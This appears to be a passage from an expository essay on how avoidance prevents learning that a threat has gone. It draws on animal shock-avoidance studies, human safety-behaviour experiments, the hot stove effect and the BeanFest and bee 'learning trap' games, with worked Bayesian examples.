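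This learner is simpler than a Bayesian one because it doesn't consider whether the shock has been switched off or what it would gain by checking. It learns what happens when it stays because it sometimes fails to jump, whereas the dogmatic agent follows its policy without random mistakes.

Strains of rats also differ. Wistar-Kyoto rats, an unusually inhibited strain, learn to avoid nearly every shock. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* points out that a rat that always avoids the shocks can't notice when they stop, and that this partly explains why the strain keeps responding.

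But missing evidence isn't the only reason avoidance persists. By the end of an extinction session these rats responded less, which suggests they had begun to learn that the shock was gone. Yet they avoided again on the first trial of the next session. Housing them in pairs to reduce their anxiety made them stop sooner within a session but didn't prevent this first response.

A Bayesian rat might do this if it thought the shock could return from one day to the next. If it gave that a probability of 10 per cent, and a shock was as bad as 100 responses, responding once at the start of each day would be a worthwhile precaution. After many safe days, though, it should think a return less likely. A rat that keeps making the same first response through a long run of safe sessions is either learning very slowly or not basing its response on an estimate of risk.

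### Differences in what the animals were able to do

How quickly animals learn to avoid a shock also depends on the procedure. Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats*, note that about a quarter of rats in standard experiments freeze at the warning signal and avoid poorly. When the signal lasted much longer, every rat learned to avoid perfectly. The poor avoiders were apparently able to learn, but froze when the signal meant the shock was near.

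If the experimenter removed the shock, a rat that freezes would stay through the whole signal and find that no shock followed. A rat that runs away in time would miss this evidence. The rats that had been worst at avoiding the shock would therefore be in the best position to learn that it had stopped. If one rat runs and another freezes, they can end up with different beliefs about the shock even though they were equally frightened.

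This also makes it risky to treat the dogs in the shuttle box as typical. They faced a very painful shock, and they had a simple response that always worked and enough time to carry it out. These conditions helped them learn quickly, then left them almost no chance to discover that the shock had stopped. Laughlin and colleagues changed how their rats behaved by moving the threat of shock further away in time, without weakening it.

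### Is it a belief at all?

Researchers can only infer a dog's expectations from its behavior, so they have trouble distinguishing a false belief from a habit that no longer depends on any belief. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (2022) lists habit, an exaggerated sense of threat and a general tendency to avoid as possible processes behind avoidance that serves no purpose. It counts avoidance as maladaptive if it keeps the animal away from something relatively safe, or if it has a downside such as the loss of a reward.

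The missing signs of fear don't settle the question either. *Avoidance learning* (2015) treats the shuttle-box results as evidence that fear isn't necessary for avoidance, since the dogs kept jumping after many signals without a shock. (It describes the signal as a buzzer instead of the lights and gate.) But a dog that jumped after two seconds had experienced only the first two seconds of the signal. It could have grown calm about those and still feared what it thought would follow if it stayed. Such a dog might show no fear on an ordinary trial but a great deal when a glass barrier kept it from jumping.

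An animal can keep jumping without showing fear, and there is evidence that it can also stop avoiding without losing every trace of the old association. Wyrwicka describes an experiment in which nerve cells in cats' hearing system continued to respond to the signal after the cats had stopped avoiding. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) calls the animal evidence on whether removing fear also ends avoidance scarce and mixed.

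A different procedure could help to separate these explanations. In most avoidance experiments, the response that prevents the shock also ends the signal. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (2025) criticises this and recommends a newer design in which the signal continues after the response. Suppose an animal learned to avoid the shock in this design and the experimenter then switched the shock off. Ending the signal could not be the animal's reward for responding. If it kept responding every time until it had once gone through a whole signal without responding or being shocked, and then stopped, an untested expectation would be the best explanation. If it went on responding after many such safe trials, habit would be more likely.

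## People who stop sampling after a bad outcome

Unlike dogs, people can tell researchers what they expect to happen. Researchers can also tell them what would have happened if they had chosen differently. This feedback prevents or corrects many false fears, which is good evidence that missing feedback sustains them. But people's mistakes also depend on what they pay attention to, which models of ideal agents leave out.

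### Precautions that hide the evidence

*Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which volunteers learned that certain signals came before an electric shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. The experimenters then repeated one of these signals without any shocks, and only one group could still press the button during this stage. When neither group had the button, the people who had been able to press it still expected a shock more strongly than the others did.

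Bayes' rule predicts this. Suppose a dangerous signal brings a shock 80 per cent of the time and a harmless one never does. Without the button, each shock-free trial multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2, so odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 1 to 3 in two trials. If the button prevents every shock, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. If it only halves the chance of a shock, the multiplier is 0.6, and the same fall takes six or seven trials.

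*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) tested whether it matters how completely a precaution works. In both experiments, a precaution that made the feared outcome impossible kept people from learning that the threat had gone. The paper calls the wider evidence on precautions inconsistent. One possible reason is that only some precautions hide whether the threat is still there.

Precautions can increase a fear as well as preserve it. Van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) report in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* that people can become more afraid of a harmless signal after taking precautions against it. They suggest that people wrongly credit the precaution with keeping them safe. In *The degree of safety behaviors to a safety stimulus predicts development of threat beliefs* (2023), people could choose how much precaution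 to take, and those who took greater precautions expected more danger from the harmless signal afterwards. A Bayesian agent's fear could persist without new evidence but not grow, because its own choice to take a precaution is not evidence about the world.

### What exposure therapy adds

In exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly faces a feared situation and finds that the feared outcome doesn't happen. According to the theory behind the cognitive version of this treatment (Salkovskis, 1999), anxiety disorders arise when people see situations as more dangerous than they are, and avoidance, escape and subtler precautions help maintain that belief. For example, someone who fears fainting in a supermarket may grip the trolley on every visit and conclude that this prevented a faint.

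Therapists therefore often ask patients to give up such precautions, and treatment tends to work better when patients give them up. Patients who rely on precautions also tend to benefit less from treatment, though this could be partly because the most anxious patients take the most precautions.

Some precautions don't stop people from learning about what they fear. In one experiment, people who feared spiders spent a short session with a live tarantula, some of them in protective gear. Negative beliefs about spiders weakened as much in those who wore the gear as in those who didn't. Gloves can stop a bite, but the wearer can still see whether the spider tries to bite, which is evidence about how spiders behave.

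A patient who is convinced that a situation is dangerous may be right, given the probabilities they assign, to refuse to test it. A therapist can make the test worth taking by giving the patient a reason to think the danger is less likely, or by starting with a milder version of the situation, just as the agent at the doors could drop a stone before going through. Even so, many patients don't recover fully, and relapse is common. Some may conclude that the situation is safe only when the therapist is there, as a dog might have learned that staying was safe only behind the glass barrier.

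### The hot stove effect

The volunteers in the shock experiments had good reason to be afraid at first, but a run of bad luck can also produce a lasting fear of something that was never worse than the alternative. Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They proposed that ordinary learning could explain why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and resist change, which researchers usually put down to character or culture.

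Suppose a new restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a diner's own cooking also turns out well half the time. The diner knows the success rate of the home cooking but initially considers every success rate for the restaurant equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives an estimate of (good meals + 1)/(meals + 2) for the restaurant, which starts at 50 per cent. The diner keeps going back as long as the estimate is at least 50 per cent.

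If the first meal is bad, the estimate falls to 33 per cent and the diner never returns. A good first meal raises the estimate to 67 per cent, which is just as far from the truth, but the diner goes back and gets evidence that can correct it. The table compares many such diners after three evenings with diners who eat there three times whatever happens.

| Estimated chance of a good meal | Diners who return only while the estimate is at least 50% | Diners who always return |
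|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 33% | 50% | 0% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Average estimate | 46.7% | 50% |

Of the diners who can give up, 62.5 per cent underestimate the restaurant, compared with half of those who always return. The difference grows with time because diners who can give up leave as soon as their bad meals outnumber their good ones, and if half the restaurant's meals are good, all of these diners eventually leave. Even if 60 per cent of its meals were good, two-thirds of them would eventually leave permanently and go back to worse cooking.

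The diner is applying Bayes' rule correctly. Under the diner's prior, restaurants that serve a bad first meal do have an average success rate of 33 per cent. Some are much worse than that, and the diner will overestimate them forever, but this does no harm because the diner has no reason to go there. The downward bias appears across everyone who has tried the same decent restaurant. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option in this way. A bias arises even if they only sample the option less when they think it is inferior.

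This diner considers only the next meal. An optimal diner with γ = 0.99 would go back after one or two bad meals and give up only after the first three were all bad. At the restaurant with a 60 per cent success rate, this reduces the chance of leaving after an unlucky start from 40 per cent to 6.4 per cent. But a patient diner can still give up too soon, like Rothschild's seller.

Rich and Gureckis (2015) note in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that the hot stove effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single uncertain option. Games in which people must tell many similar objects apart provide better evidence.

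### Good beans that nobody eats

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) describes one such game, BeanFest. Players must survive on a planet where the only food is beans, which vary in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean adds or removes 10 units of energy, and players learn a bean's effect only by eating it. In the first experiment, 88 students saw each of 36 beans three times and then judged whether each was good or bad. They correctly identified 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones.

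Fazio and colleagues tested whether people learn the bad beans better because they pay more attention to bad outcomes. They ran the game with 208 more students and told half of them what each rejected bean would have done. These students learned good and bad beans equally well, while the others again learned the bad ones better. The difference should have appeared in both groups if attention to bad outcomes had caused it.

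Feedback about rejected beans didn't remove all of the players' pessimism. Both groups tended to judge a new bean as bad when it resembled known good and bad beans equally. This second bias must have another cause, because it was no weaker in the group that saw every result.

Another experiment, with 137 students, varied the points they could gain or lose. In one version a good bean earned 10 points and a bad one lost 2, and in the other a good bean earned 2 and a bad one lost 10. Under the rule for risky tests, a student who considers only the present bean should accept it in the first version unless the chance that it is bad is above 83 per cent, and in the second only if that chance is below 17 per cent. The students accepted 73 per cent of beans in the first version and 63 per cent in the second. Those who accepted more beans also had a smaller gap between their knowledge of good beans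 and of bad ones.

In the most direct test, Fazio and colleagues gave 75 students a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. The note recommended these beans to some students and warned others against them, and each version was true for some students and false for others.

Players who were wrongly told the beans were good tried them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Those who were wrongly told the beans were bad mostly kept avoiding them through all 15 encounters. At the end, they judged these beans much less accurately than any other group. In an earlier version with a milder tip, only about half of the players believed it, but those who did showed the same pattern.

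### A learning trap without bad luck

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a *learning trap* as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. In their experiments, players collect honey from cartoon bees that differ in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. Only two of the features determine whether a bee is dangerous. For example, a bee might be dangerous only if it has both six legs and spots. A player gains 1 point for approaching a friendly bee, loses 3 for approaching a dangerous one, and neither gains nor loses points for avoiding a bee.

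A player stung by a spotted, six-legged bee may blame the legs, avoid all six-legged bees, and so never discover that the striped ones are friendly. In a round of 16 bees, a player who knows the full rule approaches 12 and earns 12 points, while one who avoids all six-legged bees earns 8. Each kind of bee always gives the same result, so the lower score isn't due to bad luck.

*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of players in the 2018 study learned the full rule when they saw results only for the bees they approached. Most of the others used a single feature. When players also saw results for the bees they avoided, most found the full rule.

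FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, lists two successful replications of this result by other researchers. In one of them, the groups' use of the one-feature rule differed by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original study. Li and colleagues also found the effect in an experiment with 215 adults. In the final test, 39 per cent of players with limited feedback and the original payoffs used a one-feature rule.

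In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested how the order of early experiences affects the trap. They used three features instead of four and assigned 75 to 80 people to each condition. The table shows which rule players followed in the final test. The rest followed neither rule consistently.

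| Feedback | Order of the early bees | Full rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bees | Random | 72% | 5% |
| Approached bees only | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Approached bees only | Dangerous bees before one of the friendly kinds | 40% | 43% |
| Approached bees only | All friendly kinds before the dangerous one | 54% | 29% |

With a random order, 21 per cent of players were trapped. That share doubled when players had an early loss that one feature seemed to explain. Showing people every friendly kind first didn't reduce the share below 21 per cent, though slightly more people learned the full rule.

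### What frees people, and what doesn't

Rich and Gureckis used a computer model of category learning to look for ways out of the trap. In the model, the learner gradually pays more attention to features that seem useful. Giving each bee its own distinguishing marks, or hiding one feature on a quarter of trials, helped the simulated learner after 20 rounds. After only four rounds, the marks helped slightly and hiding features hurt performance. When Rich and Gureckis tried such measures on people, neither worked. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding unique marks, hiding features or making the results partly random either left the trap as common as before or made it harder for people to learn anything.

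When Li and colleagues reversed the payoffs, so that most bees lost players 1 point and a few earned them 3, players with limited feedback were much more likely to find the full rule. They suggest that frequent losses made people pay closer attention. The direction of the error may also have mattered. In this version, someone who relies on one feature approaches too many bees and discovers the mistake by losing points, just as someone falsely told that bad beans are good discovers the error by trying them.

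Watching someone else choose can also help people escape the trap. In Hayes and colleagues' first experiment, with 174 adults, trapped players watched a virtual player choose bees but didn't see the results. When the virtual player used the full rule, nearly 40 per cent of the trapped players went on to discover it. When the virtual player used their own one-feature rule, 93 per cent kept using it. Players who already knew the full rule ignored a virtual player who used a worse one.

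Even so, most trapped players stay trapped. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports the same result in five experiments, mainly because observers had trouble working out the other person's rule from their choices. For example, seeing someone approach a six-legged bee helps only if the observer notices that the bee had stripes.

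Liquin and Gopnik found in 2022 that four- and five-year-olds tended to explore more than adults in a similar game and were less likely to fall into the trap.

### Short-sighted or inattentive?

A player who avoids a friendly kind of bee may be choosing sensibly given what they believe. Suppose a player is 80 per cent sure that an untried kind is dangerous. Approaching one has an expected loss of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 points, but if the kind turns out to be friendly, the player gains a point at every later meeting. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if more than 11 later meetings remain. In Li and colleagues' game each kind appeared 40 times, counting the final test, so this player should have tried it early on. A player who was 95 per cent sure would need more than 56 later meetings, and so should never have tried it. The experimenters inferred people's rules from their choices, which doesn't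 show how sure they were.

People do take the future into account to some extent. Rich and Gureckis found two effects that would not appear if people cared only about the next reward. In their 2015 bee experiment, with 101 participants, those who had to approach a bee to learn about it approached more bees in the first round than those who saw every result. In *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information* (2018), they found that people explore an uncertain option more when they expect to meet it more often.

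Their exploration is still some way from optimal. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people avoid uncertain options when they are very uncertain overall, which is when they have most to learn. In the thesis *Principles of Human Information Seeking and Exploration*, Abir compared people's choices with the best possible strategy and concluded that people seek useful information while limiting their mental effort.

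Limited attention could explain the bee trap even in people who value information. A player who looks only at legs sees the six-legged bees as a single kind, half of them dangerous, and loses a point on average by approaching one, so sampling more of them seems wasteful. When Rich and Gureckis stopped their simulated learner from shifting its attention between features, it learned more slowly but escaped the trap. It also escaped when it could shift its attention but received the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees. The learner was therefore trapped only when its attention narrowed and its feedback depended on its own choices.

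Economists usually explain too little exploration by the cost of experiments. In slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), a discussant instead attributes it in the bee game to players neglecting relevant features. If so, the trapped player is more like the overconfident firm, which never considers the true value of its baseline, than the dogmatic agent, which considers the truth but gives it too little weight. But the player's error is easier to correct than the firm's. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only 5 per cent of players who got full feedback and saw the bees in random order ended up with a one-feature rule, so most people evidently can consider the second feature once the results give them a reason to.
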